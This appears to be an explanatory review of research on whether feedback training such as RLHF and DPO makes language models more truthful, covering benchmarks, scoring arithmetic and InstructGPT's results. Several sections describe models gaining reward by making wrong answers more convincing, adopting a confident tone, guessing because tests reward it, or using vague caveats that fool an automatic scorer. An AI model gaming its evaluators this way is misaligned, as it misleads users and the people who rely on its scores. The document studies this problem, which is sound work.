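# Evidence that feedback training improves the factual accuracy and truthfulness of language models

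## What feedback training is and how factual accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of existing text, then on feedback. People, other models or automatic checkers judge its outputs, and the developers adjust the model to produce more outputs like those that scored well. Developers used this kind of training for ChatGPT and the assistants that followed it. All of them still sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, an error researchers call hallucination.

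Researchers disagree about whether feedback training makes answers more correct or only more convincing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that training passes this preference on to the model, so a plausible invention is rewarded more highly than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier findings that people prefer answers that agree with them. In one experiment, training on human ratings raised people's approval of a model's answers without making more of the answers correct. Other evidence shows measured gains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list feedback training among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, though they argue that confident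 guessing survives training because most tests reward it. Both views may be right about different models. Judging a particular model requires knowing whose judgement its training used and having a measure of correctness that the model cannot improve merely by saying less.

### From base model to feedback training

A base model is a language model that has only gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and a remark about the calendar of 2009, the sort of stray text that surrounds such sentences on the web.

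Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write example answers, and the developers train the model to imitate them, using the same next-word objective as before. For the prompt above, an annotator might write only "George W. Bush was president in 2006." After enough examples, the model answers questions instead of continuing the document. Later developers followed the pattern set by OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers.

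The developers then collect judgements instead of examples. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and an evaluator (the person, model or program whose judgement supplies the feedback) ranks them. Suppose a plain answer reads "George W. Bush, who served from January 2001 to January 2009", and a livelier one reads "George W. Bush, a hugely consequential president who served from 2000 to 2008". The livelier answer has the years wrong, so an evaluator who checks the dates will rank it lower, but one in a hurry may well not.

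The developers use many such rankings to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to give any answer a single score. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that evaluators prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the evaluators' choices. The formula has no term for truth, so Bush's dates affect the score only to the extent that evaluators noticed them or that correct answers share some other feature evaluators liked.

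In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimizing too hard for its scores produces answers that score well but aren't what people want. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the ratings used to train the reward model.

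Lambert gives the same prompt about 2006 to Tülu 3 405B, a model that went through these stages and some others. It named Bush, gave the start and end dates of his two terms, and stopped. Both it and the base model named the right president, so it was no more correct on the question itself. Lambert uses the example to show a change in form. He describes preference training as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability, though he also rejects the view that training after pretraining is superficial. One answer about a famous president cannot show whether feedback also adds correct content.

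Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, has the same goal as RLHF but does not use a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The developer trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, such as the two Bush answers. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the model as it stood at the start. Like RLHF, DPO depends on the evaluator's judgment. If the hurried evaluator picked the livelier answer, both methods would push the model towards the wrong dates.

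Some developers use another language model instead of a person to rank the answers. In a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. For the 2006 prompt, a program with a list of presidents and their terms could score both Bush answers without relying on anyone's opinion. A score computed from the true answer is called an oracle reward. "Feedback training" covers all of these methods. Unlike SFT, which only gives the model examples to copy, they also use rejected answers to teach it what to avoid.

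### Four kinds of measure

Hallucination has two meanings, and a result can hold for one but not the other. In the wider sense, a hallucination is a false claim. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the phrase "plausible but false statements" and gives an example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In the narrower sense, a hallucination is a claim that a supplied text does not support, whether or not it is true.

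*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements that a model makes because they are common in its training text. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, and some people would answer them wrongly because of a popular misconception. Larger models of the time did worse on the test than smaller ones. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, which suggests that the misconceptions, rather than the phrasing, caused their worse results on the original test.

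An answer counts as truthful on TruthfulQA if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. Their best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same measures.

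TruthfulQA includes few questions about obscure facts, so a model can stop repeating popular myths but still invent details such as people's birthdays. Lin and colleagues tested a first batch of questions on GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without that filter. Any model compared with GPT-3 on the filtered questions therefore has an advantage. Independent checkers also disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, so small differences between models mean little.

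*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Each has one short, stable answer on which two annotators independently agreed. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The marking is strict about hedging, so a model gets credit for uncertainty only if it declines to answer. For example, a response that names the right footballer and adds that another man may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", counts as incorrect.

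Annotators kept a question in SimpleQA only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, so high error rates on it are weak evidence of how often a model errs on the questions people usually ask. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of its questions are bad. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 prompts in *SimpleQA Verified* after finding incorrect labels, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics.

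A larger gap is that Wei and colleagues leave open whether skill at short answers carries over to long ones. Later evidence suggests that it does so imperfectly. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions, first on their own and then within a longer request. The models' short and long answers often didn't match. Accuracy also depended on where in the long answer a fact came up, and one mistake tended to be followed by another.

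*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks long answers claim by claim. It splits each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks every one against a chosen source. The paper tested models on writing biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. An answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its facts that the source supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answered. ChatGPT scored 58%, with about 35 facts per biography.

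The method assumes that whether the source supports a fact is never debatable, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every fact counts equally, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Precision also ignores omissions. One biography of Mary I of England scored well although it left out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true, since Wikipedia may not mention it.

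Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves passages and has a language model judge each claim. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score on average, but single verdicts are less reliable. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its errors were accepting claims that the source did not support. An average can still be roughly right with some of these errors, but they are a bigger problem for a training method that rewards every accepted claim.

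Many tasks give the model a document to summarize or answer questions from. Accuracy on these tasks is measured by checking whether the output adds anything that is not in the document. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that on such "closed-domain" tasks, 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's contained invented material. A current legal benchmark, which appears alongside Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also checks each piece of work against the task's source documents. Work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

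A check of whether a source document supports a model's statements can pass false statements, such as errors repeated from the document, and fail true ones that the document doesn't support. A model can also do well on this check by copying a few safe sentences from the document.

Calibration, which researchers often report alongside these measures, is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Wei and colleagues tested calibration by asking models to give a percentage confidence with each answer, and separately by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. Models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues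 reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This is a real drawback, but it differs from a loss of accuracy. A model that picks at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is right only about a quarter of the time.

### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

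On short questions with one correct answer, every response is right, wrong or declined. So

accuracy + error rate + abstention = 100%,

where each term is a share of all the questions and abstention includes "I don't know". Take three invented models and 100 questions. Baseline answers everything. Cautious declines often. Informed answers everything and knows more.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong when not right |
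|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 of 60 = 100% |
| Cautious | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 of 60 = 33% |
| Informed | 55 | 45 | 0 | 45 of 45 = 100% |

Cautious and Informed both make fewer errors than Baseline, so either result could be reported as a reduction in hallucinations. Only Informed gives more correct answers. Cautious gives the same 40 correct answers as Baseline and declines to answer 40 questions that Baseline got wrong. That is still useful, and it takes some skill, because a model that declined 40 questions at random would have lost about 16 of its correct answers.

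Two real models that OpenAI compared on SimpleQA show the same pattern. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Errors fell by almost two thirds because the newer model declined more often, while accuracy fell by two percentage points. The models differ in more than their feedback, so the comparison illustrates how declining affects the scores but cannot show what caused the change.

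The last column of the table gives the wrong-when-not-right rate, which is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. This rate isolates the tendency to guess but does not reflect how much the model knows, so Informed and Baseline both score 100% even though Informed has 15 more right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones.

Some benchmarks publish this figure as a "hallucination rate", a name that is easy to misread. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 expert questions, define it as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong, partly right and declined ones. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, scored 88%, which The Decoder correctly took as a sign of overconfidence, not ignorance. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* described the rate as wrong answers divided by all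 answers and reported it next to an accuracy of 54%. Under that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total, which is impossible. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model didn't get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

A single score that combines right and wrong answers has to set a penalty for wrong ones. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a right answer, none for declining, and deducting p points for a wrong one. Jackson and colleagues set p at 1, which gives Baseline −20, Informed 10 and Cautious 20. At p = 0.6, Cautious and Informed tie at 28, and below that Informed leads. Which of these two models is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a wrong drug dosage does more harm than a wrong quiz answer.

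Long answers need the same care, except that claims are counted instead of questions. If a model makes 100 claims and 70 are correct, its precision is 70%. If after training it makes 50 claims and 42 are correct, its precision has risen to 84%. False claims have dropped from 30 to 8, but correct ones have also dropped, from 70 to 42. Min and colleagues found that two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40% on biographies. Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography, of which about 7 were supported. Vicuna made about 46, of which about 18 were supported, so it gave readers more supported facts but also far more unsupported ones. Min and colleagues advise reporting the share of declined prompts and the average number of facts alongside the score.

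## Why rewards could make a model more truthful, in theory

Feedback training could in principle fix a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. The people who write example answers don't know which facts a model learned in pretraining, so some of their answers contain facts it never learned. Training the model to copy those answers also trains it to assert things it has no basis for. In feedback training the model writes its own answers, so a scorer who knows the truth can mark down the guesses.

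### How copying could teach guessing

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made this argument in a public lecture in April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). The Decoder reported two of his examples. Suppose the example answers give "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars. If the model already learned this in pretraining, the example only teaches it to state what it knows when asked. Now suppose they give "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the pretraining text never mentioned that film. The answer is correct, but the model has no stored fact to connect it to, so it learns to produce a title whether or not it knows one.

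Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained the argument at greater length and limited it to questions that a model must answer from memory, rather than tasks like summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. A model trained to copy an answer it doesn't know may memorize only that answer, which does little harm or good. If it generalizes instead, it learns to make things up. When training rewards correct answers, made-up answers score badly over many questions because most are wrong, so the model does better by relying on what it knows or declining to answer. Goldberg expects the same problem as with copied answers when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers. The small model would learn to assert facts that only ChatGPT knew and to decline some questions that it could have answered.

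One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in InstructGPT's results, the SFT model made up less information than either the base model or the RLHF model. But those results come from tasks where the model is given a document, and Goldberg's argument is about answers from memory. Other readers asked why training that adjusts the whole network would not teach the model the new fact, as pretraining does.

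Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but slowly, and it can make the model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it got worse at test questions about other facts. For every 10% of the training set made up of unknown facts that the model had learned, test accuracy was about 0.8 percentage points lower. For every 10% made up of known facts that it had learned, accuracy was about 0.7 points higher. There was a similar but smaller effect on types of question that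 were not in the training set, so training on the locations of obscure places could worsen answers about who founded a company.

The most extreme training set contained only unknown facts. At its best point in that training, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right. By the time it had learned the whole set, it correctly answered 55.8% of them. A learned habit of guessing could cause such a drop. New answers may also displace old ones, since *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Gekhman and colleagues' accuracy measurements cannot distinguish between these causes because the model always answered the questions.

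The damage also appeared late in training. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them. They tested one model on short questions, using only supervised fine-tuning. Their results support the worry about copying but don't show that rewards solve the problem.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the habit more directly with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. They proposed that a model that cannot work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question can still reduce its training error by learning what such answers usually look like. In one test, they fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions, arranging the data so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On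 new unfamiliar questions, its answers shifted towards an even split between B and C. On familiar questions, its answers still favoured the correct letter.

They then tuned a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". As new questions became less familiar, this model answered "I don't know" more often, while a model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers. When they instead attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, the resulting model declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

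Copying cannot be the only source of guesses, because base models guess too. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models would guess even if their pretraining text contained no errors. To produce only true statements, a model must in effect tell true statements from false ones, and Kalai and colleagues prove that its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling them apart. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds for models that closely match the text they learned from. A model later trained to decline to answer can escape it, so Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. Changing pretraining is riskier. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, told IBM Think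 that penalizing "I don't know" less at that stage might reduce overall performance, since nobody fully understands why pretraining works so well.

### Whether models can tell what they know

Rewarding a model for declining questions it can't answer can only work if something in the model differs between those questions and the ones it can answer. Kadavath and colleagues studied this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). According to Gekhman and colleagues, one method in that work uses the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being correct. Another trains a predictor of whether the model knows the answer to a question, and its training target is the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. Kang and colleagues cite the paper among those that found language models moderately calibrated.

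Later fine-tuning experiments tested the premise through behaviour. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". They reported how many test questions the tuned model answered and how many of those it got right, which gives these shares of all the questions:

| Training answers for the unknown half | Right | Wrong | Declined |
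|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

If the model had declined questions at random, it would have kept only about 25% right. It kept 36% right on questions it had not seen in training, so it had some usable information about what it did not know. That information was far from perfect, since the model also lost almost seven points of correct answers by declining.

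The experiment also weakens Goldberg's claim that teaching a model to answer truthfully requires reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to decline fairly well once the researchers knew which facts it lacked, but identifying those facts took more than 15 million queries. Feedback training gets similar information as it runs, because the scorer evaluates the model's own answers.

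Asking a model whether the true answer to a question is correct may be a poorer test of its knowledge than checking whether it ever produces that answer. In a preliminary comparison, Gekhman and colleagues found that asking was worse at identifying what PaLM 2-S did not know.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave newer models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist was being described. In the paper's example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and a model choosing between Fermi and Einstein may still pick Einstein. In one version of the test, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight set-ups. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about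 the relevant facts.

Hu and colleagues built these questions to trap models, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The finding is encouraging for feedback training because a model that has the facts but misuses them could become more accurate without learning new facts. But it also means a model can be rightly confident about each fact and still give a wrong answer when it has to combine them.

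### When answering pays

Suppose a scorer who knows the truth uses the marking that Wei and colleagues suggest: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong one. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k.

This is more than the 0 points for declining only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). For a question on which the model has a 60% chance of being right, the penalty changes the best choice:

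| Penalty k | Answering pays if p exceeds | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Decline |

When k = 0, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is worth making. The same is true if the scorer treats declining as an error and gives −k for both. The expected score for answering is then higher than for declining by p(1 + k), which is positive whenever there is any chance of being right. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it applies equally to wrong answers and to declining.

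Kang and colleagues tested two reward schemes in reinforcement learning. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess on a four-option question averaged −1.75 points. In the first scheme, declining to answer also lost 3 points, which made guessing the better option, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. In the second, declining scored 0, so answering was better only when the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model increasingly declined instead. *TruthRL*, a later training method, applies the same idea by rewarding correct answers, penalizing false ones and accepting "I don't know".

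Kalai and colleagues use the rule in reverse to set the penalty. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, they would deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 9 points for a threshold of 90%. They object that most tests deduct nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

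They compare a model that always signals its uncertainty correctly with an otherwise similar one that guesses whenever it is unsure. The guesser scores higher when answers are marked only right or wrong. They argue that a few specialized hallucination tests won't change this while the tests that dominate the leaderboards still reward guessing. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty whenever the search fails.

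This proof is about the best way to take a test. It explains how real models behave only if developers train and select models for high scores on such tests. Kalai and colleagues assert this but don't measure it. It is plausible, given how much attention leaderboards get, but developers can use a different reward in training. Some newer tests are also scored differently. AA-Omniscience, for example, deducts a point for each wrong answer.

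One proposal is to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for errors in the instructions of existing tests. One model could then do well at every threshold, by answering a doubtful question when the threshold is 50% and declining the same question when the threshold is 90%. If the test doesn't state the penalty, the model has to apply some level of caution without information about how its errors will be scored.

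### An evaluator who misses errors

People and reward models often can't tell whether a statement is true, though we have assumed so far that the scorer can. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. In his Berkeley lecture, he noted that raters may lack the information to check a statement, so they approve what sounds right.

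A simple calculation, made up here for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows how much this could matter. Let q be the share of a model's answers that are right. The evaluator approves a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, the evaluator's false positive rate. If each approval earns one point, the average reward is

qa + (1 − q)b = b + q(a − b).

If q = 0.6 and a = 0.9, the model can get more reward by being right more often, which raises q, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises b.

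| | Evaluator with b = 0.3 | Evaluator with b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the start | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Gain from raising q by 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Gain from raising b by 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The more careful evaluator rewards accuracy more than deception, while the more gullible one rewards deception twice as much as accuracy. The two are rewarded equally when a − b = 1 − q, which here means b = 0.5. This threshold is lower on harder questions because there are more wrong answers to disguise. If the model is right only 30% of the time, accuracy is rewarded more only when b is below 0.2.

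A smoother style that raises approval of right and wrong answers alike by 0.1 would add 0.10 in both columns, more than either of the other changes. It wouldn't reduce the reward for accuracy, since a − b stays the same, but approval can rise a good deal while the number of correct answers doesn't change.

An evaluator that misses errors also gives the model less incentive to decline. Suppose the evaluator approves "I don't know" half the time. If it approves wrong answers 30% of the time (b = 0.3), answering wins approval more often than declining when the chance of being right is above one third. At b = 0.7, even an answer that is certain to be wrong wins approval more often than declining.

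In practice, b can vary from claim to claim. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to score answers for correctness and found that their scores for unfamiliar material also defaulted to a pattern learned in training. If all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training were correct answers, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true. With such a reward model, b is high for unfamiliar material, where the model being trained is most likely to make things up.

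Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model's biographies more accurate when the reward model was trained on the model's own texts. They trained one reward model on texts written by GPT-3.5 and another on texts sampled from Llama 2 7B, the model on which both reward models were built. In Llama 2's own texts, claims that were unfamiliar to it were mostly false, so the second reward model learned to score such claims lower. After reinforcement learning, 53% of the facts in Llama 2's biographies were true with the first reward model and 64% with the second, compared with 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Both reward models led to about the same number of true facts, so the second one's advantage came from fewer false facts.

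### What the formulas leave open

Neither formula shows whether feedback training can raise q by adding knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. Teaching a model to use what it knows can still make it more accurate. On questions that the base model got right only some of the time, accuracy was 60% after fine-tuning on facts it reliably knew and 70% after fine-tuning on facts it knew less reliably. But the study used supervised fine-tuning and left preference methods such as DPO to future work. Missing facts are a further problem for reinforcement learning, because it strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time. If the right answer never comes up, there is nothing to reward.

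The formulas also assume that a 0.1 increase in q is as easy to learn as a 0.1 increase in b, which may not be true. Goldberg points out that a model may never produce "I don't know", so the scorer can't reward it. He suggests teaching the phrase by SFT first, but then the model may overuse it. Long answers are harder because they usually mix true and false claims. Schulman gave the example of a single error in 100 lines of code. Ranking whole answers doesn't show which line was wrong or how much the mistake mattered. A model might also learn a confident tone before it learns to be accurate, even if the evaluator rewards accuracy more, because the same tone works in every answer while each wrong date needs its own correction.

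## Models before and after training on general human preferences

Between 2020 and 2023, several developers trained language models on people's judgements of overall quality and measured truthfulness separately. These experiments show whether answers become more accurate when people reward the ones they like, since the raters weren't mainly checking facts. Most of the trained models did better than their base models on at least one measure of truthfulness. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the feedback rather than the supervised fine-tuning before it.

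*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) describes an early case in which OpenAI used people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries to train a model to write the kind they preferred. Raters gave this model's summaries the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size. They also rated its summaries higher for accuracy, meaning agreement with the post, though coverage of the post's content improved most. These raters could check the summaries against the post, whereas people rating a general assistant's answers often have no source to check.

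### What InstructGPT's raters were told

OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT judged outputs for a much wider range of tasks, including brainstorming, fiction and questions about history. OpenAI selected them partly by how well they flagged sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, but none of the selection criteria specifically tested fact-checking. It generally told them to skip outputs they lacked the expertise to judge. To save money, it assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. Contractors who judged the same outputs agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

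*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors' instructions changed during the project. The instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when contractors were producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. For example, under the final instructions, if a prompt asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise instead of saying "It's not totally clear". Contractors had to rank the more truthful output higher unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

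The reward model was therefore trained on the preferences of people who cared about truth but put helpfulness first. If InstructGPT still became more truthful, their overall preferences partly reflected accuracy.

### Made-up content at each stage

On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT made up content at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This comparison leaves out the model trained with SFT alone. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, includes that model. The announcement's figures combine models of three sizes.

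| | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain outputs with made-up content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA answers both truthful and informative | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The announcement gives 17.2% for InstructGPT and the paper gives 21%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. With either figure, the SFT model made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT. Training GPT-3 to imitate people's example answers was enough to remove about four fifths of its made-up content, so the improvement over GPT-3 cannot be credited to reinforcement learning.

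The table doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the problem worse, either, because OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a different SFT model. The one in the table had gone through the example answers 16 times, while the starting model had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The published figures don't include how often the starting model made things up. Reinforcement learning reduced the problem if that rate was, say, 25% of outputs, but increased it if the rate was 10%.

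The SFT model may also have looked better because it wrote less. Contractors marked only whether each output contained made-up material, so a longer output had more chances to fail. Most of the SFT data came from contractor-written prompts, and the example answers to these averaged only 38 tokens (words or parts of words). On a separate test of toxic language, the SFT model had the lowest toxicity but produced the least natural continuations, and OpenAI suggested that its outputs might be very short or degenerate. Without the lengths of the closed-domain outputs, there is no way to tell how much of the difference brevity explains.

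The contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest SFT model about 73% of the time, even though InstructGPT did worse on this measure of accuracy. That comparison covered all kinds of prompts, of which only about 12% were closed-domain, so it doesn't show that people preferred the invented details.

### TruthfulQA at each stage

On TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, most of the gain appeared after reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the share of answers that were truthful and the share that were both truthful and informative. The difference between the two is the share that were truthful but uninformative. The figures below are for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), with six sample questions and answers in the prompt. Another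 language model scored the answers.

| | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| SFT only | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| InstructGPT | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut false answers by 23 percentage points, but nearly all the answers that replaced them were uninformative, so the share of true and informative answers rose by only two points. InstructGPT gave even fewer false answers, and almost all its true answers were informative. Taken at face value, these results mean that reinforcement learning replaced uninformative answers with correct, informative ones, which a model cannot do by declining to answer more often.

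The gain ranged from very large to modest depending on the prompt. In another version, OpenAI kept the sample questions and added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain. InstructGPT's share of truthful and informative answers then fell to 31.5%, about seven points above GPT-3's 24.2%. The model gave false answers to 39% of questions, more than it had without the instruction.

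The test's designers selected some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which put it at a disadvantage. This explains little of the gap, because the advantage of the models trained by reinforcement learning was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the other questions.

The results also depended on model size. In human evaluations, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning included some pretraining text, and OpenAI also trained a version of the small model without it. This seemingly minor change raised the share of answers automatically scored as truthful and informative from 29% to 52%, compared with 19% for the small GPT-3.

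OpenAI added the pretraining text because reinforcement learning had damaged other skills, including answering questions about a supplied passage. SQuADv2 tests this skill by comparing the words of each answer with those of a reference answer. With no worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100, InstructGPT scored 59.9, and the model trained without the pretraining text scored 43.7. With a few examples, GPT-3 and InstructGPT both scored about 70. This suggests that much of InstructGPT's loss came from how it worded its answers, since a correct name inside a long sentence matches the reference less well than the name alone. On DROP, which requires some reasoning about the passage, InstructGPT remained slightly behind GPT-3 even with examples, scoring 33.3 to GPT-3's 35.3.

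### Hedged answers

The automatic scores overstated InstructGPT's truthfulness. For a follow-up post in February 2022, Evans, Lin and Hilton, the creators of TruthfulQA, had people rate a random subset of InstructGPT's answers, and these ratings were lower than OpenAI's automatic scores. The scoring model was a GPT-3 model that they had trained on human ratings. It predicted those ratings with about 90% accuracy for earlier models, whose writing differed from InstructGPT's.

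Its answers were long and full of caveats. In the scoring model's training data, caveats tended to appear in truthful answers, so the scoring model probably learned to associate them with truth. Long answers also usually mentioned something concrete about the subject, even if they didn't assert it, and this could make them look informative. An answer that made no definite claim could therefore be scored as both truthful and informative.

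InstructGPT often wrote that it was difficult to say whether something was true because it depended on several factors. Evans and colleagues count this as false if the factors don't make the question hard. For example, it is misleading to say that it's difficult to know whether a coin is magic because that depends on its age and metal. A rater has to think about the answer to notice the problem, and a scoring model that relies on tone may fail to detect it.

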